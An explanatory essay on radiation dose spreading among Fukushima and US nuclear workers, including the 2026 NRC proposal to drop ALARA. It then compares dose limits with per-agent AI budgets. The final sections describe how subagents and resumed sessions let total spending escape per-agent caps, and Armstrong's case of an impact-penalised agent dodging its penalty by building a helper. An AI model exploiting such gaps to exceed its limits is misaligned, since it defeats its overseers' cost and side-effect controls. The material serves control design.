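In June 2018 three UN special rapporteurs, independent experts appointed by the Human Rights Council, wrote to the Japanese government, mainly about people who cleaned contaminated soil and buildings outside the plant (OHCHR, *Joint Communication from Special Procedures*, 2018). The experts had information that large contractors had passed the work to hundreds of small companies without relevant experience, and that brokers had recruited many of the workers, including migrants, asylum seekers and homeless people. The allegations also included low pay, excessive hours and misuse of dose badges.

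The experts made their concerns public that August. UN News' *UN experts cite ‘possible exploitation’ of workers* (2018) quotes their concerns about "possible exploitation by deception regarding the risks of exposure to radiation", pressure on poor people to accept dangerous work, and training. The Japan Times (2018) said the statement covered tens of thousands of people at and around the plant.

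In June 2017, the government had answered an earlier letter about the lifting of evacuation orders and the decontamination programme. The experts wrote that this reply clarified a number of important issues but did not remove their general concerns. They also received a reply to their newer concerns and said in August 2018 that they had taken it into account.

Some of the criticism is credible because government inspectors had found similar problems. By September 2015, the local labour bureau had inspected 724 employers in the decommissioning work and found that 409 of them (56 percent) had broken labour or safety laws. Until about May 2011, new workers at the plant received only half an hour of training on radiation and protective equipment.

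The letter is less reliable on doses. It gives the limit for nuclear workers before the accident as 20 mSv a year, but the limit was 50 mSv in a year and 100 mSv in five years. It also says the limit for emergency work rose to 100 mSv in March 2011, but it was already 100 mSv. UN News also confused the two groups of workers. It reported 46,386 workers at Fukushima in 2016, but the letter gives that figure for the wider decontamination programme. The ministry counted 15,835 at the plant that fiscal year.

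The letter also quotes an earlier UN expert, who visited Japan in 2012 and found that many workers employed for short periods through layers of subcontractors had no proper long-term health monitoring. The government does offer such monitoring to people who worked in the emergency. By October 2025 it had issued registration cards to 19,714 of these 19,812 workers, and those who received more than 100 mSv can have regular cancer screening. Iida wants the government to extend the system to everyone who has worked in the cleanup since the emergency, a group that has received most of the collective dose.

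### Compensation since 2011

By the end of March 2026 the ministry had recognised 17 cases of occupational illness among cleanup workers at the plant, at least two of them fatal. It made the first award, for leukaemia, in October 2015.

| Illness | Cases | Main criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Leukaemia | 8 | 5 mSv for each year, and at least one year since first exposure |
| Polycythaemia vera, a related blood disease | 1 | As for leukaemia |
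| Thyroid cancer | 2 | 100 mSv, and at least five years since first exposure |
| Lung cancer | 2 | As for thyroid cancer |
| Cancer of the throat (pharynx) | 2 | As for thyroid cancer |
| Colon cancer | 2 | As for thyroid cancer |

Iida and MHLW describe the leukaemia criterion differently. In Iida's account, the minimum dose is 5 mSv multiplied by the number of years a person worked with radiation. MHLW's English report instead uses the number of years between first exposure and diagnosis. Someone who worked at the plant for one year and was diagnosed ten years after starting would need 5 mSv under Iida's version and 50 mSv under MHLW's. MHLW's version would exclude a large share of short-term workers.

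The ministry says an award means that the case meets the criteria, not that radiation caused the illness. Iida objects to the 100 mSv criterion for solid cancers and cites INWORKS, which found additional deaths at lower doses.

Most people at the site receive doses too low to meet this criterion. Nobody reached 100 mSv there in the five years to March 2026. At the contractors' average dose for fiscal 2025, a worker would need 52 years to reach it. Under the linear model, the collective dose of 890 person-sieverts since the accident implies roughly 45 eventual cancer deaths, though the ICRP warns against such forecasts. Most of those deaths would be from solid cancers, so many would not qualify for compensation.

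## The 2026 American proposal to drop the duty to reduce doses below the limit

In July 2026 the NRC proposed removing ALARA, the duty to keep doses as low as reasonably achievable, from its regulations. The individual limit would stay at 50 mSv a year, but a plant could let a worker receive up to 100 mSv in one year if that worker's recent doses had been low enough. The proposal is directly relevant to spreading because ALARA is the main American rule affecting the collective dose.

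The proposal began with a May 2025 executive order that directed the NRC to reconsider both ALARA and the linear no-threshold model. The order stated that the two "lack sound scientific basis", according to the American Institute of Physics. The proposal was published on 15 July 2026, with comments due by 31 August, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig (2026).

In July the Nuclear Innovation Alliance listed the final rule for 31 December 2026, but by September it gave the date as 17 February 2027 (Nuclear Innovation Alliance, 2026). The NRC wants the rule to take effect 30 days after publication, so on that timetable ALARA would remain compulsory until mid-March. The Energy Department, which has its own radiation rules for its laboratories and cleanup sites, has already stopped using ALARA, Fortune (2026) reported.

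### From going below the limit to staying within it

At present, American operators must use procedures and engineering controls to make doses as low as reasonably achievable. Under the new wording, they would use procedures, engineering controls and a "graded approach to dose management" to keep doses within the limits. In a graded approach, protective measures become stricter as a worker's expected or actual dose passes set levels. The NRC gives three examples:

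| Expected dose in a year | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Above 1 mSv | The operator must train the worker in radiation hazards |
| Above 5 mSv, a tenth of the limit | The operator must monitor that worker's dose |
| Above 50 mSv | The operator may use the new dose limit extension or the older planned special exposure |

Existing rules already require training and monitoring. The existing rules on radiation surveys, warning signs and access would count as the first steps of the graded approach. The NRC plans to issue guidance on further measures, such as shielding and more work planning, for doses closer to the limit.

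All three levels refer to one person's dose, so spreading a job across more workers can put it under a lower level. The example job from the first section needs 62 workers at 50 mSv each or 3,000 workers at 2 mSv each. The second plan nearly doubles the collective dose, but nobody reaches the 5 mSv level for monitoring. Operators would still have to monitor anyone who enters a high radiation area. At Fukushima Daiichi, by contrast, extra duties start at a planned collective dose of 1 person-sievert, which both plans exceed.

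The NRC repeats the ICRP's principle of optimisation, which also covers the number of people exposed. It would treat compliance with its regulations as evidence that an operator has followed this principle. But an operator could comply with all three levels in the table without considering how many people a job exposes.

Nuclear News' *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026) reports that plants that comply with today's rules would also comply with the new ones and could keep their existing programmes. Doses at existing plants may therefore change little, especially since most of the fall in collective dose came before ALARA was compulsory. The effect could be larger at a new company with no established programme, which would only have to meet the weaker duty.

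The change would also affect licensees that the NRC does not regulate directly. Many states license hospitals, radiographers and other users of radioactive material under agreements with the NRC. These states' ALARA rules must currently achieve the same essential objectives as the federal rule. The NRC proposes requiring them to be "essentially identical" to it, which would apparently stop a state from keeping ALARA as a stricter requirement.

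### What it is worth to avert a person-rem

One part of the planned guidance would still use collective dose. An operator could compare the cost of a protective measure with the collective dose it averts, and the NRC suggests $5,200 per person-rem averted as a reasonable cut-off. The operator could leave out a measure that costs more than this and let workers receive the dose, as long as each worker stays within the applicable limits.

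The figure is the value of a statistical life multiplied by the risk of a fatal cancer per rem. Economists derive the value of a statistical life from what people are willing to pay for a small reduction in their risk of death. At the ICRP's risk estimate of 5 percent per sievert, $5,200 per person-rem equals $10.4 million per death averted. The NRC states the amount in 2014 dollars, so adjusting for inflation would raise it.

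The method relies on the linear model, so an operator applying the test properly would have to count each extra worker's overhead dose, at $520 per mSv. In this respect, the guidance would be stricter on spreading than the individual limit is.

The cut-off is high enough to justify many cheap improvements. All six measures in Brookhaven's list from the 1980s fall well below it, at $3 to $580 per person-rem in 1984 dollars. But the NRC says that the amounts utilities are willing to spend vary widely and are generally well above its own figure. The guidance would allow utilities to drop measures that cost more than the NRC's figure but less than they are willing to spend.

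Suppose a plant is considering shielding that would halve the radiation in the example job. At an allowance of 20 mSv, the shielding would cut the crew from 158 workers to 77 and the collective dose from 316 person-rem to 154. Leaving aside the dose from installing it, the shielding would avert 162 person-rem, worth about $842,000 at the NRC's rate. If it costs $1 million, or about $6,200 per person-rem averted, the plant may decline it and bring in the larger crew.

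The answer could change if the plant counts its savings on labour. The shielded job needs 81 fewer people. If each would cost $10,000 to hire, train and pay (an assumed figure), the shielding would have a net cost of $190,000, or about $1,200 per person-rem, and would pass the test. The proposal doesn't specify whether operators should subtract such savings. For jobs that depend on temporary workers, whether they do could matter more than the exact value of a person-rem.

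The NRC expects the whole package, including its changes for hospitals and radioactive releases, to save industry about $9.5 million a year. At $5,200 per person-rem, an extra 1,830 person-rem a year would cancel that saving. This is about 27 percent of the 2024 collective dose of the licensees that must report to the NRC. The comparison is rough because the NRC could not quantify every saving and the reported total leaves out many licensees.

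### Whether extra workers can avert any dose

The NRC lists "additional workers" with shielding and robotics as measures that an operator could put through this cost test. This is odd, because adding workers usually raises the collective dose. If the same work is simply divided among more people, the measure adds to the collective dose and fails the test at any price. The plant might still have to add workers, but only to keep individuals within the limit.

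Extra workers can reduce the total dose if they make the work much faster. Suppose one person needs an hour to fit a heavy part where the dose rate is 10 mSv an hour, and each worker also receives 1 mSv of overhead. The total dose is 11 person-mSv. If two people can fit the part in 20 minutes, each receives 3.3 mSv from the work and 1 mSv of overhead, for a total of about 8.7 person-mSv. Adding the second worker averts 2.3 person-mSv, or 0.23 person-rem, which is worth about $1,200.

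In general, n workers who each spend t hours at a dose rate r, with overhead o, have a collective dose of

n · (r · t + o)

Adding people lowers this only if the total hours in the radiation field, n·t, fall enough to offset the extra overhead. Two people who each take half an hour would receive the same total dose from the work as one person who takes an hour, plus 1 mSv of extra overhead. An extra person outside the radiation field can also help, for example by preparing tools or watching a camera.

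An operator could also miscalculate in a way that favours spreading. Suppose 30 workers would receive 20 mSv each, and the plant adds another 30 so that everyone receives 10 mSv from the work. If the operator counted only the original crew, the change would appear to avert 30 person-rem, worth $156,000. The total dose across all 60 workers is actually the same as before, and any overhead dose would increase it. The guidance will need to state that the test applies to the whole crew, including the people added.

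### Twice the annual limit in one year

Since 1991, American rules have allowed a worker to exceed the annual limit of 50 mSv through a "planned special exposure". It permits up to twice the annual limit in a year, and the worker may receive no more than 250 mSv this way over a lifetime. The operator must first establish the worker's lifetime dose and report the exposure afterwards. The NRC has never received such a report, so it concludes that no operator has used the procedure.

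The NRC thinks the paperwork probably discouraged operators. Very few probably needed the procedure anyway, since the NRC's records showed no reactor worker above 50 mSv in the ten years after 1985. If lack of need is the main reason, an easier version may also go largely unused.

The new version is the "planned occupational dose limit extension". It would let a worker use allowances left over from earlier years, under these conditions:

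- The operator, and the worker's employer if that is a different company, authorise the extension in writing before the worker exceeds the ordinary limit.
- The operator explains the purpose, the expected dose and the risks, and instructs the worker in ways to manage the dose.
- The operator checks the worker's doses for the current year and the previous four.
- The worker's total is no more than 100 mSv for the current year and no more than 250 mSv for all five years.
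- The worker is not a minor and has not declared a pregnancy.

If P is the worker's total dose over the previous four years, in mSv, the most that an operator could authorise for the current year is the smaller of

100 and 250 − P

A worker who averaged 37.5 mSv or less over those four years could receive the full 100 mSv, but one who received 50 mSv in each year would get no extension.

The text doesn't require a worker to have done radiation work in those years. A new recruit with no earlier dose would have the largest unused allowance and could receive 100 mSv in the first year. Before 1991, the age formula made such people valuable to contractors for the same reason.

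The five-year cap also has a gap, because it applies only when an operator authorises an extension. Another paragraph states that the dose from an extension does not count towards the ordinary annual limit later on. On a literal reading, a worker with no earlier dose could receive 100 mSv in each of the first two years and 50 mSv in each of the next three. That would total 350 mSv in five years, compared with the ICRP's recommended maximum of 100 mSv. The NRC may not have intended to allow this much, because it describes the extension as keeping doses within a multi-year average. A cap on every five-year period, with or without an extension, would close the gap.

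In explaining the extension, the NRC writes that operators sometimes install shielding or "use additional workers to spread out the dose" to keep individuals below the limit, and that this may take more time and money than the risk justifies. The table shows how a higher allowance would affect the example job. The last column uses the ICRP's risk estimate of 5 percent per sievert for a worker who receives the full allowance.

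| Allowance per worker | Workers needed | Collective dose | Added risk of a fatal cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 mSv | 158 | 3,158 person-mSv | 1 in 1,000 |
| 50 mSv | 62 | 3,062 person-mSv | 1 in 400 |
| 100 mSv | 31 | 3,031 person-mSv | 1 in 200 |

When workers are equally skilled and access is easy, raising each worker's dose from 50 to 100 mSv halves the crew and doubles each worker's risk, but lowers the collective dose by only 1 percent.

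The extension would do much more where skilled workers are scarce. Suppose a plant has only 31 specialists, and newcomers take twice as long. With a limit of 50 mSv, the specialists can do about half of the job and the plant needs 61 newcomers for the rest, for a collective dose of 4,573 person-mSv. With extensions, the specialists could do the whole job for 3,031 person-mSv, a third less. This is the best argument for the extension, although the plant would be asking a small group to accept a high dose to spare a larger one.

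A plant that could use the extension would need fewer extra people, and it would also have less financial reason to add shielding. Brookhaven's method divides a worker's yearly cost by the dose allowance. By that method, a plant should pay up to $10,600 to avoid a person-rem when the allowance is 50 mSv per worker, but only $5,300 when it is 100 mSv.

### The NRC's reasons and the objections

The NRC argues that ALARA has lost its focus on what is reasonable. It says that operators came to feel they had to use any available way of reducing a dose, however small the benefit, and that inspectors could enforce the duty inconsistently because nobody could say when a dose was low enough. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) notes that the NRC considered clarifying ALARA but thought this would not solve the problems.

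The agency's chairman, Ho Nieh, denies that workers would be less safe. In an NRC press release, he said that the dose limits would stay the same and that the proposal removed "unnecessary ambiguity". The NRC also said in a statement that dropping ALARA was not a retreat from radiation protection.

Some licensees and other commenters have wanted a change like this for years. In 2015 the NRC received three petitions against the linear model. The petitioners argued that low doses are beneficial and asked, among other things, for a worker limit of 100 mSv a year and an end to ALARA. Commenters said that ALARA had imposed excessive costs and held back innovation.

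The NRC rejected those petitions in 2021. It found no convincing evidence that low doses are beneficial, and it explained that ALARA required only reasonable measures, not the lowest possible dose. It still says this description is correct, so its present case depends on how people have applied the duty. The complaint that ALARA lacks a stopping point is fair, but the NRC could address it by keeping ALARA and adopting the $5,200 figure as the usual cut-off.

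A more serious objection is that the 50 mSv limit was always meant to be combined with ALARA. When the NRC declined to adopt the ICRP's lower limit in 1991, it was relying on ALARA to keep doses well below 50 mSv. In 2012 its staff recommended preparing the case for a lower limit, and the commissioners refused. The NRC dropped a wider revision of the rules in 2016 because it judged that the existing framework, which included ALARA, gave adequate protection. The 2026 proposal would keep the 50 mSv limit but remove the duty to reduce doses below it.

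The NRC also acknowledges that ALARA has generally led to low doses, and that practices based on it are why workers rarely come near the limits. Low doses under ALARA are therefore poor evidence that the limits alone would keep doses low. But the American collective dose also fell for several other reasons, and most of the financial ones would remain if the duty were dropped.

### What studies of nuclear workers show

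Whether spreading dose does any good depends on the cancer risk at low doses. Contrary to what the executive order suggested, the NRC concluded that no accepted alternative to the linear model is ready for use in regulation. It also rejected limits based on a safe threshold, because scientists have not established one for cancer.

Gilbert and colleagues (2020), whom the NRC cites, concluded that a threshold for harm, if one exists, is no higher than 10 mSv, a fifth of the annual limit. If they are right, spreading a job among more workers so that each receives 20 mSv instead of 50 mSv would not bring anyone's dose into a harmless range.

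The largest body of direct evidence comes from INWORKS, the study of French, British and American nuclear workers. Richardson and colleagues published its updated results for solid cancers in the *BMJ* in 2023. They linked the dosimeter records of 309,932 workers to death records and compared death rates at different cumulative doses. By the end of follow-up, 103,553 workers had died, 28,089 of them from solid cancers.

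The death rate from solid cancer rose by 52 percent per gray, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 27 to 77 percent. At that rate, accumulating 100 milligrays, roughly 100 mSv, would raise a worker's death rate from solid cancer by about 5 percent. The NRC gives the ordinary chance of dying from a solid cancer as 20 percent, so the increase is very roughly one extra death per 100 such workers. The ICRP's risk estimate of 5 percent per sievert gives one in 200.

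Richardson and colleagues also analyzed doses below 100 milligrays separately. The estimated increase per gray was about twice as large in this range, but less precise. If risk rises more steeply at low doses, spreading is worse than the linear model implies. However, the confidence interval includes the slope for the whole group, so the result is also consistent with a linear relationship.

The study also lacked individual smoking histories for most workers, and early dosimeters were less accurate. Leaving out lung cancer changed the result only modestly, which suggests that smoking does not explain it. The estimate was also higher among workers hired in later years, whose doses employers had measured more accurately. In 2024 the INWORKS researchers reported that deaths from most types of leukaemia also rose with dose.

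Results are less consistent in the Million Person Study, a set of American studies covering about a million workers and veterans exposed to radiation. In one of these studies, of 135,193 nuclear power plant workers, Boice and colleagues (2022) found that leukaemia, apart from one chronic type, increased with dose. They found little evidence of an increase in solid cancers. This counts somewhat against the INWORKS estimate, but it doesn't establish a threshold, because a study of that size could easily miss a small increase.

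A calculation shows why. Suppose that a fifth of a group would die of solid cancer without the radiation, and that radiation adds 5 percentage points to that risk per sievert. For the extra deaths to exceed twice the normal statistical variation, the group would need about 26,000 people if everyone received 100 mSv, and about 2.6 million if everyone received 10 mSv. These are minimums, because they assume that researchers know the group's normal death rate exactly.

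The number of people a study needs to detect any resulting deaths rises with the square of the reduction in dose. If a dose is divided among ten times as many workers, the study needs about a hundred times as many people but has only about ten times as many, so any deaths are much harder to detect.

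## Budgets split across many AI agents and sessions

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as a file editor or a web browser. Many agents can now start other agents, called subagents, to do parts of a task, and a long task may run over several sessions. If each agent or session has its own spending limit but there is no limit on their number, a task can cost far more than its user intended while every agent and session stays within its limit. Radiation dose limits have the same gap when they apply to each worker but not to the total dose from a job.

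### How a task gets divided

Developer documentation from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, explains in *Subagents in the SDK* that a main agent can start several subagents at once, each working in its own conversation and returning only a final message. For bigger jobs, Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows* describes scripts, written by Claude, that start dozens to hundreds of agents per run. *Dynamic Workflows (Claude Code)* gives the limits as 16 agents at a time and 1,000 per run. With one setting switched on, a single request can lead to several runs in a row, for example one to understand some code, one to change it and one to check the change.

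Budgets for agents usually count money or tokens, the short pieces of text a model reads and writes, but some count actions. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives the examples of a purchasing agent that may spend $500, an agent that may make 20 changes to live systems during an incident, and a research coordinator that may make 100 paid calls to outside services. An operator could also let each agent make, say, two small departures from an approved plan before it has to ask.

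Many of these limits apply to one agent or one stretch of work. In Anthropic's software kit for building agents, a developer can limit the number of turns an agent takes, but can also resume the agent after it stops. The kit's dollar limit covers a single call to the software. Anthropic's *Track cost and usage* says that spending from earlier in a resumed session does not count towards the limit, and that clearing the conversation restarts the budget. A developer who sets a limit of $10 and resumes the session 29 times has therefore allowed about $300 of spending.

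The kit's cost total includes subagents, so the dollar limit presumably covers the subagents a call starts. But one of the kit's token counts excludes them, so a developer who watched only that count would miss most of the work in a heavily delegated task. Kelly reports in *Subagent Permissions Are Inherited by Default*, a post on a vendor's blog, that the kit has no spending cap unless the developer sets one.

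Limits on the number of agents often apply only to those active at the same time. By default, OpenClaw, another agent program, allows five active children per agent and eight subagents running at once. When one finishes, another can start.

### How caps of 10 add up to 300

Suppose a developer expects a task to use 100 units, which could be dollars, thousands of tokens or file changes, and caps each agent at 10. The developer expects about ten agents but sets no limit on the number. The main agent sends ten agents to read the code, ten to change it and ten to check the result. These 30 agents can use up to 300 units in total without any of them exceeding its cap. With 1,000 agents, the total could reach 10,000 units.

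Agents can get around a budget without anyone intending it. When a subagent reaches its cap with the work half done, the obvious next step is to start another, and the main agent may be unable to see the total used.

Each new agent also uses part of its allowance before it does anything useful, so the overhead formula for radiation work applies here too. Say the task has 100 units of productive work and each agent spends 2 units on reading its instructions and finding its place:

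| Cap per agent | Agents needed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10 units | 13 | 126 units |
| 5 units | 34 | 168 units |
| 3 units | 100 | 300 units |

A developer who reacts to a large bill by tightening the cap on each agent may therefore make the next bill larger.

### What extra agents cost in practice

A new subagent normally loads its own instructions, the project's instruction file and descriptions of its tools. It doesn't receive the main agent's conversation or earlier results, so the main agent has to repeat any information the subagent needs. The subagent may also read files that the main agent has already read.

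Anthropic reported in June 2025, in figures quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, that agents typically used about 4 times as many tokens as chats and that systems with several agents used about 15 times as many, or nearly 4 times as many as a single agent. Anthropic also estimates that teams of coding agents use about 7 times as many tokens as a standard session when the members work in planning mode, because each member is a separate copy of Claude with its own conversation.

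Some of the extra tokens in these ratios improved the work and did not just add overhead, since Anthropic's multi-agent research system beat a single agent by 90.2 percent on the company's internal test. Isolating the overhead would require comparing one agent with many on the same tasks at the same quality.

Dividing a task can even save tokens. An agent sends its whole conversation back to the model with every request, so long conversations get expensive. If each turn adds 1,000 tokens, one agent that takes 60 turns sends 1.83 million tokens in total. Six agents that take 10 turns each send 330,000, or 720,000 if each needs five more turns to understand the task. The price difference is smaller, because providers charge less for text that the model has recently processed. With radiation, by contrast, splitting the same work among more people normally increases the total dose.

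### Overruns so far

Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, collected 63 confirmed cases of agents overspending between 2023 and 2026, using public reports from 21 software projects. One user lost about $2,150, and another spent $235 in four days on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In a wider set of 110 reports, which includes missing features as well as actual losses, Khan attributed 27 mainly to agents retrying in a loop and 11 to agents delegating to several other agents at once. A second person who sorted the reports by cause agreed only moderately with Khan's categories. The catalog shows that these failures recur, but it can't be used to estimate how common they are because Khan searched specifically for them.

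*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) describes the largest single loss, a $47,000 bill from a research system in which two of the four agents kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days in late 2025. The system had no budget, so a cap on each agent would have stopped this loop, but it would not have stopped a system that kept starting new agents.

### Taking the child's allowance from the parent

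A developer can close the gap by attaching the budget to the task and counting every agent's use against it. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes a design for software that runs agents and counts each use against the agent responsible and every agent above it in the chain. The account at the top then shows the total use.

A parent agent could still promise its children more than it has, so several designs also deduct a child's allowance from the parent's balance when the child starts. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) states the rule for every agent A as

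c_A + Σ B_child ≤ B_A

where B_A is the agent's budget, c_A is what it spends itself, and the sum covers the budgets of its children. Applying the rule at each level, from the bottom up, proves that the whole tree of agents cannot spend more than the budget at the top. Retries draw on the same budget, so they do not break the rule. A program can check a planned tree before any model runs. But the proof assumes that each agent really does stay within its own budget.

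Under this rule, the task with 100 units goes differently. Leaving out the main agent's own spending:

| Step | Main agent's balance | Held by subagents | Spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task starts | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Nine subagents start with 10 each | 10 | 90 | 0 |
| Six finish, having spent 7 each, and return the rest | 28 | 30 | 42 |
| Two more start with 10 each | 8 | 50 | 42 |
| The remaining five finish and spend everything | 8 | 0 | 92 |
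| The main agent asks for another subagent with 10 | Refused | 0 | 92 |

The total stays at 100 units throughout. Eleven subagents have run, and the twelfth needs either a smaller allowance or a person's permission. A subagent may divide its own 10 units further, but the parts cannot add up to more than 10. The main agent must also cover every subagent's overhead from the same 100 units. With separate caps, each new subagent would have added another allowance to the total.

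In the version Ye and Tan built, a coordinator reserves 10 to 15 percent of the budget, divides the rest equally or by the expected difficulty of each part, and takes back what the agents don't use. Sizing the shares by difficulty is a little like the French rule that scales a short-term worker's dose allowance to the length of the contract, except that the agents' shares must fit within a total.

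In a test of a three-agent system on 50 research topics, with a total budget of 100,000 tokens, the agents' budgets always added up correctly. In one trial, though, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the monitor stopped it, because the monitor learned how many tokens a request had used only after the request finished. The overrun is more informative than the perfect score, since a program can easily hand out budgets that add up correctly.

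Small errors in the rules for splitting a budget can let an agent exceed it. *Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) describes a software library that deducts a child's allowance from its parent's and does not let a child be unlimited if its parent is limited. An early version accepted negative allowances, so a parent with 100 units could give a child −50 and end up with 150. Sikaroudi fixed this in the next version.

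Shrinking the limit at each step down also isn't enough to cap the total. *Bounded Agents* (2026) has six ceilings, including one on irreversible effects and one on "blast radius" (roughly how much damage the actions could do), and a ceiling can only fall as work passes from agent to agent. Thirty subagents with 10 units each would meet that condition under a parent with 100, but together they could use 300. The design therefore also has the surrounding software keep a running record for the session. *L3M* (2026) instead treats a child's allowance as a loan from its parent. The system refuses any loan larger than the parent's balance, and the loan returns to the parent when the child retires.

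### Reserving before spending

Even a shared budget fails to limit spending if several agents check it at the same moment. Khan tested this with three subagents that each spent 0.023 cents. In the flawed version, each subagent checked the balance, waited for the model's reply and then recorded the cost. All three saw an untouched budget and went ahead.

The careful versions set aside 31 units of money before each request because nobody could know its exact cost in advance.

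| Method | Cap | Subagents that ran | Total spent | Trials over the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check first, record afterwards | 60 | 3 | 69 | 30 of 30 |
| Reserve from a shared budget | 60 | 1 | 23 | 0 of 30 |
| Split into three equal allowances | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| Split into three equal allowances | 100 | 3 | 69 | 0 of 30 |

Khan used settings that made the model answer almost identically every time, so the 30 trials demonstrate a mechanism but provide little evidence of how often it occurs. In the third row, each subagent got 20 units but needed 31 to start, so none could start, just as a radiation job is impossible when the dose limit is below the overhead dose.

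In another test, Khan tried five widely used tools on an agent stuck in a retry loop. The tools either count steps or add up the cost after each request. All five exceeded a 2-cent cap in every trial, while the version that reserved the cost before each request never exceeded it.

Reserving money based on a cautious estimate ties up some that the agent won't spend. Khan's standard method set aside 4 to 6 times the real cost. In a trial with 40 small tasks and a cap of 5 cents, it ran 22 tasks, refused 18 and left about a fifth of the money unspent. Counting the tokens exactly beforehand removes almost all of the excess but adds one to two seconds to each request. Reservation is also less reliable for models whose hidden reasoning isn't covered by the limit on output length.

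### A ledger that outlasts the session

A system that reserves money for an agent needs a rule for when to return it to the shared budget. Zhu and Wang describe a task with permission for two payments, one each for agents A and B. B makes its payment. A sends a payment request, but the reply gets lost, so the controlling program treats A as failed and returns its allowance to the shared budget. B then uses that allowance for another payment. When A's original request goes through, the task has made three payments with permission for two.

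Their remedy is to keep an uncertain payment charged to the budget until there is proof that it did or did not happen, and to write it off permanently if no proof ever comes. Waiting a long time does not count as proof. The ledger has to satisfy

available + in transit + reserved + quarantined + committed + forfeited = issued

where "quarantined" covers requests that may have taken effect and "forfeited" covers those written off. The ledger sits in durable storage, so it survives a crash. Zhu and Wang deliberately crashed programs that shared a budget, and also checked the design with a tool that searches through possible sequences of events. The budget held in every sequence they tried, though they did not test it with live models or in commercial use. They also proved a limit on any such system. If agents lose contact with one another, they cannot all remain free to spend the same last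 unit, so each needs a share of its own beforehand.

Claude Code already keeps part of the record needed to budget across separate sessions. It saves a session's total cost and restores it when somebody resumes the session, but the restored cost doesn't count toward the dollar limit. A developer can subtract that cost from the task's budget and set the remainder as the next call's limit. This can go wrong after a crash, when the final report may show a cost of zero. American dose records had a similar weakness, since records of a worker's earlier doses could reach the central file after the next job had begun.

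### A total that brings in a person

A budget for a task is only an estimate, and some tasks justify using 300 units. The aggregate limit can therefore trigger a review, as a planned collective dose of 1 person-sievert does at Fukushima Daiichi. In the example, the main agent could have to report when the units used and reserved total 80, while enough remain to finish something useful.

The reviewer should not be another agent in the same chain. In *AESP* (2026), a design for agents that make payments, a human signs the creation of each subagent, and all requests for review go to that human. A parent agent cannot approve its child's request. Hundreds of subagents would need hundreds of signatures, so the design suits payments better than reading files.

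Existing products have several controls of this kind. Anthropic's *A guide to cost visibility and control in Claude* describes hard spending caps for an organization, a group or a single user. According to Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code*, Claude Code shows a confirmation prompt the first time a workflow starts. But the "ultracode" setting, which has Claude plan a workflow for every substantial task, turns off the warning about large workflows and one of the limits on simultaneous subagents.

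Caps on users and groups also don't cover spending that isn't assigned to any of them. When Claude works in a shared Slack channel, for example, Anthropic bills the organization, so an administrator has to set a separate limit. A user can also split one task into three, each with its own budget of 100 units, just as a planner at Fukushima Daiichi could split a job to stay below the threshold. An organization-wide cap catches this only if it is fairly tight.

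### Armstrong's argument about subagents

Stuart Armstrong found a related gap in a theoretical method of limiting side effects. An agent under an impact penalty tries to maximise

reward − μ × penalty

where the penalty measures how much the agent has changed the world, or its own power over the world, and μ sets the weight of the penalty. In Armstrong's *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020), a robot on a grid earns its reward when any robot reaches a blue button. The penalty depends on a red button. It rises if the robot could reach the red button more quickly than it could have from its starting position, eight moves away.

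The short route to the blue button passes close to the red one. If the penalty is heavy enough, the robot takes a long detour. But it can also build a second robot and send that one along the short route. The penalty still measures how quickly the first robot could reach the red button, and the first robot hasn't moved, so the second can stand beside the red button without adding to the penalty.

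This works only if the first robot gives up control of the second, because being able to order it onto the red button would count as the first robot's own power. The second robot also still causes a penalty if it presses the red button. The rule has weakened from "do not gain the power to press it" to "do not press it".

Some versions of the penalty are even weaker. One compares each moment with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing on its latest turn. Once the second robot is running, the first can stand still forever and incur no penalty, whatever the second does. A budget that restarts with each session has a similar flaw, because it also ignores what happened earlier.

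Armstrong points out that it is hard to say what a subagent is, which complicates the obvious fix of including subagents in the penalty. The robot could instead roll a boulder towards the blue button. The boulder cannot choose to turn towards the red button, but that is also true of a robot whose program never lets it. Armstrong also shows that the agent may not need a helper. If it can stop itself from turning while it walks, it can take the short route without gaining any power over the red button.

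The comparison with budgets is only partial. Armstrong's robot builds a helper because the penalty makes that worthwhile, while the agents in the 300-unit example need not even know about their caps. The problem is also easier in software, because the program that starts subagents can keep a list of them. An even better method is to count actions where they take effect. Zhu and Wang send every protected action through a gateway that checks the budget. A database that allows 20 changes for a task can enforce that limit without anyone having to define what counts as a subagent.

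### Where the comparison with radiation breaks down

A dose limit protects workers' health and fairness between them, but a copy of a model may have no such interests. Even if it does, nobody has shown that using more tokens harms it, so sharing a budget evenly has no obvious benefit for the agents.

Caps on single agents are still useful for containing faults, though the user mainly cares about total use. Ye and Tan gave agents 70 programming problems, once with a limit of 50,000 tokens and three rounds of revision, and once with no token limit and up to six rounds. With the limits, average use fell from 34,606 tokens to 3,461. The success rate fell from 60 to 53 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. The agents with limits also saw how much budget they had left, so the caps may not explain all of the savings.

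Whether a total makes sense depends on what it counts. Money and tokens add up exactly, so they raise no dispute like the one over the linear no-threshold model. Side effects don't add up as neatly. One agent may delete a file that another created, so the ledger shows two changes even though the disk ends up unchanged. Two edits that are harmless separately may break a program together. Ten small departures from a plan, all within tolerance, could produce something that nobody approved. A budget is the wrong tool for actions that shouldn't happen even once, such as erasing the only copy of a customer's records.

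A safe radiation dose, if there were one, would apply to each worker separately, but agents often share the resource that has the threshold. If a service fails above 100 requests a minute, 30 agents that each send 10 a minute will bring it down. Spreading requests across agents doesn't protect the service, so it needs a limit on the total, even if smaller totals do no harm.

New agents are also much easier to get than new workers. American contractors had to recruit and train their jumpers, whereas a main agent can start a subagent with a single instruction. Adding an agent at least uses some of a budget set in money or tokens. If the budget limits file changes instead, starting an agent uses none of it, and 30 agents bring 30 allowances with almost no effort.

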